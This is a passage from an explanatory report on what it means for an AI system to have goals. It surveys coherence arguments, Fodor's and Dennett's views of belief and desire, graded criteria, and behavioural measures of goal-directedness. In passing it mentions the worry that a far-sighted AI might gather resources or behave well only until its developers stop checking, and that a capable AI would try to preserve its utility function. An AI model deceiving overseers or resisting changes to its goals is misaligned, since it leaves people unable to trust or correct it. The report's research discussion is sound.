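The construction works because it treats everything the agent did as part of the outcome. Richard Ngo examines this step in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment among outcomes, only one of which can happen, so most of these preferences are hypothetical. But an observer sees a series of actual choices over time. To call these choices coherent or incoherent, the observer must decide whether an outcome is the state of the world at an instant or the entire course of events.

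Ngo takes Yudkowsky's example of someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose that only the city and the money matter, and that she could have stayed in any of the cities for free. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be what it is worth to her to be in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, including whatever she expects to do from there. Each trip shows that the next city is worth at least $50 more to her than the last:

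V(J) ≥ V(F) + 50

V(B) ≥ V(J) + 50

V(F) ≥ V(B) + 50

Adding these up gives 0 ≥ 150, so no values for the three cities fit her choices. But if outcomes are entire courses of events, she may like round trips, in which case paying $150 for one is consistent.

Even if outcomes are states, an observer can't prove that the traveller is incoherent. Her values might have changed on the way, and no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo accepts that a very capable AI would probably try to preserve its utility function, because changing it would usually lead to worse results by its current standard. A harder problem is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the trip. If those differences matter to her, V(F) at the start and V(F) at the end are the values of two different states, so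 her choices involve no contradiction.

If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we usually call that inconsistent, even though she now remembers refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves. Ngo therefore thinks we can learn something about real behaviour from coherence only if we restrict outcomes to the features that humans consider important. He would rather stop using formal coherence as a predictor and talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of an outcome were useful, though he still stood by the broad argument.

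Once someone has specified the outcomes, the axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. The bettors in the previous section looked inconsistent because the experimenters assumed that people care only about the money and the odds. That assumption was reasonable for gamblers, but researchers know much less about which differences between outcomes might affect an unfamiliar AI system's choices.

### Narrowing down the utility functions

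If too many utility functions are available, one could try counting only the simple ones. This would exclude the functions constructed from complicated policies, because each contains a full description of its policy. But the construction adds only a line to that description, so every simple policy still has a simple utility function. Twitching all the time is one of the simplest policies, so this restriction would not rule it out.

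There is even a simple function that rewards only the twitches themselves. Let each twitch be worth a third as much as a twitch one step earlier. All possible later twitches together are then worth at most

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

of a twitch now. An agent with this utility function would never skip a twitch to save its power supply, so it would behave exactly like the robot. Simplicity also excludes too much. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah counts human well-being as a goal, although it is much more complicated than twitching.

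Another proposal is to count only utilities over states of the world. If a twitch leaves no trace in the state, a utility function can no longer reward the robot for having twitched. The traveller who goes in circles also counts as inconsistent again, if we ignore lasting effects of the trip such as her sunburn. But this excludes goals that people obviously have. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play an entire song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

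The robot also qualifies because a utility function can give every state the same value, and every policy maximises such a function. To exclude the robot, we would have to require that the agent's acts affect its expected utility. With that requirement, having a goal comes close to meaning that the agent steers the world towards some states and away from others. That is a reasonable description of having a goal, but it comes from the requirement we added rather than from consistent choice.

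There may be good reasons to expect trained systems to fit this description. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually score a system by the outcomes it produces, so a system that wastes its money on round trips will score badly and training will change it. This evidence comes from the effects of training. The theorem adds only that if the system has preferences over states and satisfies the axioms, it must weigh those states by their probabilities.

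Ronny Fernandez suggests a third restriction in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it leaves out a connection between coherence and goals. He proposes asking whether maximising expected utility is the best explanation of what a system does. The robot has no goal by this test, because "it twitches" explains its behaviour at least as well as any utility function does.

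This proposal handles the robot better than the others, but its answer can depend on which situations the observer considers. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They make exactly the same moves, and "it plays to win" is a much shorter explanation than a list of the table's entries, so both programs seem to have the goal of winning. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. The rule change serves the same purpose as the spoiled food in the experiments on rats.

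### Beliefs and desires that merely fit

Several philosophers deny that an agent must have the beliefs and desires that the theorem assigns to it, even when we have agreed on the outcomes, its choices are coherent and a utility function explains them well. Lyle Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences also fit a different kind of belief combined with a different rule for choosing.

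In his example, we replace each probability p with a strength of belief b = 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. We then replace expected value with

score = Σ (b − 1) × V

The woman's probabilities of arriving on time and late by bus, 0.7 and 0.3, become strengths of 7.3 and 3.7. Arriving on time by bus is worth 98 to her and arriving late is worth −2. Her new scoring rule subtracts 1 from each strength before multiplying, so the bus scores 6.3 × 98 + 2.7 × (−2) = 612. The taxi scores 8.55 × 70 + 0.45 × (−30) = 585. These are nine times the original scores of 68 and 65. Every other option's score is also multiplied by nine, so all her choices stay the same.

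The new strengths of belief aren't just probabilities on another scale, because her strengths for being on time and being late add up to 11, while the certainty that one or the other will happen has a strength of only 10. Her choices can't show whether she has probabilities and maximises expected value or has these other beliefs and follows the other rule. The usual description is simpler, which is a good reason for decision theorists to use it, but her brain may not work that way.

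Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), arguing that these theorems cannot be used to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are or to justify maximising expected utility. One difficulty is that real people violate the theorems' axioms. If having beliefs and desires just meant having preferences that the theorems can represent, gamblers with inconsistent preferences between two bets would have no beliefs about the odds and no desire to win.

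## Is a goal a state inside the agent or a way of predicting it?

Suppose a neuroscientist could examine the woman's brain in complete detail as she gets into the taxi. Some philosophers think he would find a state that represents arriving on time and helps move her legs, and that this state is her goal. Others think she could want to arrive on time even if he found no such state, because we can reliably predict what she does by treating her as someone who wants this. We can't tell which view is right from her choices alone.

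### Goals as inner states

The best-known defender of the view that goals are inner states was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) contains a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) and quotes its central claim, that having an attitude such as a belief or desire is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935–2017)*, Fodor thought his theory showed that the core of everyday talk about beliefs and desires is correct and fits a purely physical world.

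Fodor thought the brain contains something like sentences in an inborn code. If the woman wants to be on time, her brain holds a formula that means "I arrive on time" in a way that makes her try to arrive on time. If she believes she will be on time, her brain holds the same formula in a different way, and she relies on it as information. The physical structure of each formula matches its logical structure, so a mechanism that responds only to the shapes of formulas can reason with them, as a computer does. Given "If there is a strike, the bus will be late" and "There is a strike", it can produce "The bus will be late".

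Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), as quoted in Dennett's 1988 *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, sets two conditions for such states. They must be about something, so that a belief can be true or false and a desire fulfilled or unfulfilled, and they must help to cause what happens. On this view, Zynda's puzzle about the two scales of belief has an answer, because one of the two descriptions matches the formulas in the woman's brain better, even if we can't tell which from her choices.

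Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that an inner state could meet both conditions and still not explain behaviour in the right way. A soprano who sings a word on a high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske required that what a state is about should help to explain why it has its effects. He thought that learning could bring this about. Food rewards a rat only when it is hungry. If pressing a lever then produces food, hunger comes to make the rat press the lever. Hunger has this effect because pressing led to food, so Dretske calls it a desire for food. A later section discusses other accounts that depend on a system's history.

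Another argument for an inner code is the number of things people can think and want. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that when engineers add ten per cent more inputs or words to an artificial system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain somehow avoids this, and language is the only system we know that builds endless new messages from a limited stock of parts. Dennett thinks some version of Fodor's hypothesis will probably prove correct, but he denies that it has to be, and he notes that every detailed model of such a code has run into the same growth in complexity.

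He also warns that putting desires into words makes them look more like sentences than they are. A customer who asks for baked beans doesn't want a particular number of beans. If the waiter insisted on a number, she would have to name one, and might then feel bound to want exactly that many.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett had set out his alternative ten years earlier in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. She could take the *physical stance* and trace the effects of every electric current until the machine printed its reply. She could take the *design stance*, ignoring what the parts are made of and following the program's instructions. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complicated for even their designers to predict in either of these ways. She could instead take the *intentional stance*,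 work out the best move for a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expect the computer to make it.

Intentional predictions take much less work but can go wrong in more ways. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down, while an intentional one fails if the machine breaks down or the program has a weakness. Even so, the opponent can ignore most of the legal moves in a typical position, because perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering.

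To predict a person this way, we start with the beliefs and desires she ought to have. We assume that she believes the truths that matter to her and that she has been in a position to learn, and that she wants things like food, comfort and survival, plus whatever she thinks will get them. We need a specific explanation only for false beliefs and strange desires.

In 1971, Dennett said that his definition left open whether the chess computer really had beliefs and desires. By 1981, he held that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance was enough to really have them. This seems to include far too much, since even a lectern behaves as it should if it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose the desire to fit that behaviour, and the twitching robot fails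 for the same reason.

Dennett anticipated Filan's objection that such a definition fails once we can compute a system's behaviour directly. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict every finger movement and sound a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who didn't notice this would miss a fact that doesn't depend on the observer.

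Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes the idea more precise. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, and then changes some dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter method is to describe the bars and list only the dots that break the pattern. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so listing nine wrong dots would take about 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars no longer saves any bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

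He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square will be off. In principle, someone could arrange the squares to form a computer that plays chess. Anyone could then predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion squares for a few hundred thousand steps. Working out White's best move and predicting that the computer will play it would be less reliable but far quicker. The pattern that makes this shortcut work exists even though the rule determines everything that happens.

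Dennett accepts that two such patterns can fit the same person. Two observers might each predict Ella's behaviour slightly better than the other on some days, treat their own failures as noise, and disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself. If neither can improve by learning from the other, Dennett thinks no further fact decides what Ella really believes and wants, whereas Fodor would say that facts about her brain do.

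*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can interpret it that way. This would rule out patterns that come mainly from the interpreter's ingenuity.

### A queen that comes out early

In his review of *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program stated this rule. The tendency could arise, for example, in a program that scores positions by how many squares its pieces attack. A queen can attack more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out raises the score.

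In *Real Patterns*, Dennett shows how sharp patterns can appear without a sharp original. He starts with black dots scattered loosely around five centres. A program then repeatedly picks three dots in a column at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. Black bars with fairly clean edges emerge, although nothing in the program specifies bars. Dennett suspects that people's beliefs and desires are related to their brains in a similarly indirect way.

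Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that a system need not represent the rules of its reasoning, as long as it represents the thoughts it reasons with. The chess program does represent the positions it considers. Fodor's reply suggests that getting the queen out is a tendency of the program but not one of its goals, which someone could test by blocking the queen's path. A program that wanted the queen out would give something up to free it, whereas one that counts attacked squares would bring out a bishop instead. But the same test would show an observer using the intentional stance that "wants to attack many squares" predicts the program's moves better. With enough tests, Dennett and Fodor could attribute the same goal to the program.

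### Answers from a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a case that is harder for Dennett. Programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

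Suppose a machine that only matches text produces an argument for taking a taxi, with a good answer to every objection. You can predict its replies well by taking the intentional stance and treating it as if it wants you to take the taxi. But no state in the machine stands for your taking a taxi, so a realist such as Fodor would deny that it wants you to.

Dennett can answer that nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. If each remark allowed only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 30 remarks could go 10³⁰ ways. He argues in *True Believers* that his test seems shallow but in practice severely limits what a system that passes it can be like inside.

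This answer doesn't cover small tables. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so the table player in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* would fit easily on a phone. In the comments on that post, one reader suggested that goal-directed behaviour went into making the table. The reply was that some goal did determine the moves, but it need not be inside the program. This seems right, because the table only records the results of somebody's comparisons.

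### A target that does nothing

Imagine a delivery robot with an address in its memory under the label "goal". A fault has disconnected this memory from the steering, and the robot drives round the same block all day, whatever the address is.

Fodor and Dennett would agree that the robot doesn't have the goal of reaching the address, but for different reasons. According to Dennett's 1988 review, Fodor holds that whether a state is a belief or a desire depends on how it connects to the rest of the system, while what it is about depends mainly on its causal link to the thing it stands for. On this view, the stored address could stand for a place without being a desire to go there. Dennett holds that only a feature's role in regulating behaviour can make it a representation, so for him the idle address doesn't represent anything to the robot. He compares a system that merely stores information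 to a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English.

The address might affect the robot's driving without being its goal. If storing a longer address drained the battery faster, the robot would slow down, but the slowdown would have nothing to do with where the address is, just as the glass's breaking has nothing to do with what the soprano's word means. Anyone looking for a goal inside a system therefore has to change the stored outcome and check whether the behaviour changes to suit it. Researchers who find information about outcomes inside a neural network face the same problem, as a later section explains.

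### Search that took place earlier

Suppose engineers let a chess program search for an hour in each of several million positions, then train a network to produce the chosen moves immediately. The network also plays well in positions it has never seen, so it isn't just a lookup table. Although the network doesn't search, assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves about as well as the same assumption predicted the original program's.

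Such a network could work in at least two ways. It might estimate how likely each legal move is to lead to a win and play the move with the highest estimate. It would then represent winning and use that representation to choose a move, although it never looks further ahead. Or it might go straight from features of the position to a move, without any state that stands for winning. Fodor would say that only the first network has the goal of winning. Dennett has no reason to distinguish the two as long as they play alike.

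The difference would matter if the engineers wanted the network to lose. They could make the first network play badly at once by setting it to play the move with the lowest estimate, but they would probably have to retrain the second. Either network would keep playing to win until somebody changed it, whereas a grandmaster who sees good moves at a glance can still try to lose if a friend asks her to.

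Dennett can handle these cases by requiring that the intentional stance also work when the rules or rewards change. But to know how a system would respond to changes nobody has tried, an observer needs to know something about how it works.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

Some writers no longer look for a single line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo lists six features that make a system more goal-directed. For each feature, the last column of the table gives an example where it is missing.

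| Criterion | What the agent does | Example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A model that predicts share prices but ignores the effect of its own forecasts |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of acts, including long ones | A Q-learner that looks up stored values |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A clerk who follows the rule book whatever happens |
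| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A driver who thinks only about the next junction |
| Coherence | Acts as a unit to carry out the plan it judges best | A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes and throwing them away |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans when circumstances change | The neighbour who waits for a bus during the strike |

Ngo treats each of these as a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. The chess network trained on earlier searches does little planning but deals flexibly with new positions.

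Ngo also proposes that we describe an agent's goals in the agent's own concepts instead of as utilities over states of the world. This helps answer whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any piece. If nothing in the mouse distinguishes one piece from another, it can't want one in particular. In the maze where every door was red, the agent's goal depends on whether it has learned to pick out doors or red things. The proposal can also describe the goal of the musician who wants to play a whole song. But nobody knows how to find all the concepts in a trained network, and there isn't even an agreed definition of a concept.

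Ngo allows these concepts to refer to rules or to the agent's own thoughts as well as to outcomes. An agent could have the goal of never lying, even when a lie would prevent many other lies. This agent would score low on consequentialism and wouldn't be choosing the rule for its expected outcome. Ngo's idea of a goal is therefore broader than the one this report began with.

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed another graded account in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). He describes a system's agency by its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Ngo treats planning as part of goal-directedness, but Dung lists the two separately, so on his account the chess network could be strongly goal-directed and hardly plan. Neither account gives a way to combine the scores, so if one system plans better and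 another adapts better, we can describe the difference but not say which is more goal-directed.

### Five tests for a definition

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness, and drew five tests for any definition of it:

- It must restrict what counts as a goal, since every policy maximises some utility function.
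- The more goal-directed a system is, the more its goals should help us predict it, compared with a description of its mechanism.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better to new situations.
- They should also pursue goals over longer periods.
- A system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue their goals more efficiently.

The accounts do roughly as follows.

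| Test | Inner states | Intentional stance | Ngo's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Yes, to what the system represents | Partly | Yes, to what its concepts can express |
| Explanatory gain | Not required | Yes, by definition | Not required |
| Generalisation | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes, through flexibility |
| Far-sightedness | Not required | Not required | Yes, through scale |
| Competence | Success not needed, efficiency not guaranteed | Yes | Success not needed, efficiency likely |

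An inner goal doesn't guarantee that a system will adapt. A robot may represent its charging station and steer towards it, yet push against a wall until its battery runs out because it has no way of finding a detour.

Shimi, Campolo and Collman thought the intentional stance failed the first test because Dennett doesn't say what a goal is. This is a little harsh, since he does tell observers to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. That works for animals, which need food and safety, but it is much less clear what an unfamiliar AI system ought to want.

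They mainly complained that Dennett never says how much better an intentional explanation must be, or whether it must be more accurate or easier to use. People adopt the stance very readily. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned what they typed into questions. ELIZA's simple rules predict its replies better than any desire we might attribute to it, so the users' attachment doesn't show that it had goals. The next section covers attempts to quantify this comparison.

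The competence test separates wanting something from being good at getting it. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one, and an observer using the intentional stance attributes her losses to what she doesn't know. It is less clear that a more goal-directed agent should be more efficient. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed avoiding extreme side effects with systems that pick at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the best. Such a system gives up some efficiency, but it still ranks options by how well they serve its goal.

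The far-sightedness criterion comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk. Psychologists call a rat's lever pressing goal-directed even if the pellet arrives within seconds, and Dennett sets no minimum period. Writers on risk care about long periods because a system has little reason to gather resources, or to behave well only until its developers stop checking, unless it cares about what happens later. That is a good reason to ask how far ahead an AI system's goals reach, but the woman who wants to be on time in half an hour has a goal just as much as someone saving for retirement. Far-sightedness therefore seems to describe what an agent wants rather than how goal-directed it is.

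## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

An observer needs a possible goal for a system before comparing an intentional explanation of it with a mechanical one. Computer scientists call the search for such a goal *inverse reinforcement learning*. An algorithm starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to a policy.

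Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, and if nothing earns any reward, all policies are equally good. Doubling rewards, like rescaling a utility function, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. An observer can rule out many of the other candidates by watching the agent in new surroundings, as long as the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity is much worse if the agent may make mistakes.

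### Three explanations of one policy

Suppose the woman with the interview takes the bus on ordinary days and a taxi during a strike. Her reward function and her *planner* produce this policy, and the observer can't see either. The planner is whatever in her turns a reward function into a policy. With the scores from the first section as rewards, at least three combinations of planner and reward function fit her policy.

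| Planner | Bus and taxi, ordinary day | Bus and taxi, strike | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 68 and 65 | 18 and 65 | Bus, then taxi |
| Takes the lowest reward | −68 and −65 | −18 and −65 | Bus, then taxi |
| Ignores reward and follows a fixed rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Bus, then taxi |

The same trick works for any policy π. If planner p turns the reward function R into π, define a planner −p that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Given the reward function −R, it produces

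(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A third planner, p_π, outputs π for any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. All three combinations predict every choice she would make, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length K of the shortest program that writes the explanation out. Someone who has p and R can get the policy by running p on R, and someone who has the policy can write down the planner that ignores reward. Each step takes only a few lines of code, say c at most:

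K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c for every p and R that fit. So the explanation that she ignores reward is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R also adds only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish between them either.

This assumes a programming language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find sensible is longer than these odd ones. It would have to include all of a person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price she offers for a keyboard. Her behaviour alone doesn't show how much of that price comes from bias and how much from wanting the keyboard.

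The minimiser is less of a problem for deciding whether she has a goal, because choosing the lowest value of −R ranks outcomes exactly as maximising R does. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that mistook −R for what she wants and maximised it would put her on the bus during the strike. The planner that ignores reward matters more to whether she has a goal, because if it is the right explanation, she has no criterion that affects what she does.

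People attribute goals to each other all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how others plan that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. Measuring goal-directedness requires such assumptions too. Researchers typically assume that an agent chooses well most of the time, then check how well this assumption fits the system's behaviour.

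### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between an intentional and a mechanical explanation into a calculation. Its example is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a *device*, it reacts to the square in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, this takes a table with 24 entries, and there are about 10¹⁴ such tables. If the triangle is an *agent*, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes the best move for getting there. Both explanations allow for some random moves.

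The observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

P(moves | agent) is an average over the four goals and different error rates, and P(moves | device) is a similar average over reaction tables. The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the better explanation has the lower number.

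| Path | Device | Agent | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path is about 940 times (e^6.85) as likely if the triangle is an agent. The long detour is also evidence that it is an agent, because this balloon is hard to reach and few reaction tables would lead there.

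For random movement, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, but both of the explanations it compares predict the movement poorly. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either explanation. Because the method has no third option, the 92 per cent means only that the device explanation fits better than the other one.

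The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. On one path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. Treating it as an agent with a fixed goal gave a score of 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent's score improved to 30.3, much better than the device's. Their list of goals didn't include avoiding walls, and an observer who added that goal might reach a different verdict on the triangle that follows the walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and say that the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

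They also accept that a system can be an agent without comparing anything. Their example is the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights. The calculation can therefore show that a goal explains behaviour well, but it can't show that the system considers outcomes when it acts.

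### Changing what an act leads to

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, if a system only ever makes one choice between two acts, its behaviour is already so simple that a goal can't shorten the description. Second, because the calculation uses only what a system actually does, it may classify something as an agent when it fits a goal only by luck, like the rock that happens to block a pipe. Their own test, described in the first section, is whether the system would act differently if its acts had different effects.

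They turn this test into a procedure for experimenters. For the mouse on the ice, the ordinary variables are which way it heads, where it lands and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanisms here are the mouse's rule for choosing a direction, its chance of slipping and the cheese's chance of being on the right. The experimenter changes one mechanism, keeps it changed over many trials so that the mouse can learn about the change, and then checks whether the mouse's rule has changed. If it has, she draws an arrow from that mechanism to the rule. Once she has done this for every mechanism, an algorithm uses the arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

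Changing the ice tests the rat experiments' belief criterion, and moving the cheese tests their desire criterion. But the mouse may learn from new trials before the experimenter checks its rule, so even a Q-learner could pass. Adams and Dickinson ruled out such learning in their rats by withholding the food during the test.

### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to guess a particular goal. They ask whether a policy would be close to optimal for many different reward functions. Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random, and the other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does well on it:

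G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

A robot can stay in its room or go to the other one, and each room has a random reward. It has four policies: always go to room A and stay, always go to room B and stay, never move, and always move. Choosing a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4. The first policy is best if room A has the higher reward, and the second is best if room B does, so choosing the best policy for a random reward gives each of these two a probability of 1/2. Their G is therefore (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The other two are never best unless the rewards are exactly equal, so their G is 0.

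Nobody can compute G exactly for a large system, because there are too many reward functions. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell which way each policy was generated. If the classifier gives a probability P that a policy came from a random reward, Bayes' rule gives G = P / (1 − P). For the robot that always goes to room A, P should be 2/3, so G is again 2.

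They also use a third way, in which only a few situations earn reward. An agent may have to take many steps to reach one of these, so the policies that do well should be more far-sighted. Xu and Rivera tested the idea in 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and four acts. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose acts that led straight back to the same situation, which high-scoring policies did less often. These policies also tended to pass through situations that led to more of the other situations.

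Xu and Rivera then tried something similar with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every *token* (a word or part of one), and others with feedback on one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. When they tried the classifier on models trained on different maths problems, it gave the highest scores to models with feedback on one token, lower scores to those with feedback on ten, and the lowest to those with feedback on every token.

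The classifier had evidently learned something about how much feedback a model received, but this may have little to do with goals. A model that gets feedback on one random token is still learning to predict text, and its training doesn't reward it for bringing about an outcome several steps later. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a different kind of classifier on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained for one of two tasks, and it did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This isn't strong evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because that classifier was given the networks' raw weights instead of their activations, and networks that do the same thing can have very different weights.

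### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a score for how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. The score is meant to improve on Kenton and colleagues' test, which gives only a yes or no answer that can depend on which variables the experimenter labels as mechanisms.

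In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. It can see where the cheese is and goes either towards it or away from it. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the observer wants to know how goal-directed this is if getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

The observer needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave, and it would be unfair to assume that it never makes mistakes. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves exactly this average and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, which gives the score its name. With a single decision, these policies have the form

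π_β(act | situation) = exp(β × EU(act)) / Σ exp(β × EU(each available act))

EU is the expected utility of an act in that situation, and β measures how rational the mouse is. If β is 0, the mouse picks at random. As β grows, it makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes that lose a lot of expected utility become rarer than those that lose little. If β is negative, it favours the worse act. When there are several decisions in a row, the calculation of EU also allows for the later ones being imperfect.

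The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability from guessing at random, added up over its decisions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(act | situation) − log(1 / number of acts) ) ]

For this mouse, the formula gives a probability of going towards the cheese of

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

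If a mouse goes there 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is a probability of 0.8, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives an average of log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Average log-probability | Score |
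|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese thus scores as high as one that always gets it. This is because the score doesn't change if we multiply every utility by a number a and add a constant b. The score was meant to behave this way, since utilities have no natural unit or zero point. The property holds because the policies with an average utility of u on the old scale are the same ones that average au + b on the new scale, and the most random of them is still the most random. Changing the utilities to 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese, for example, doubles the best β to log 4 but leaves the predictions the same. The proof works for any a except 0, including −1, which turns seeking cheese into avoiding it.

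In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if a system does worse than a random one. The mouse that avoids cheese would then score −0.69. The unsigned score isn't exactly wrong about this mouse, since it does seem to be pursuing something, but it only measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese. The sign of β shows whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

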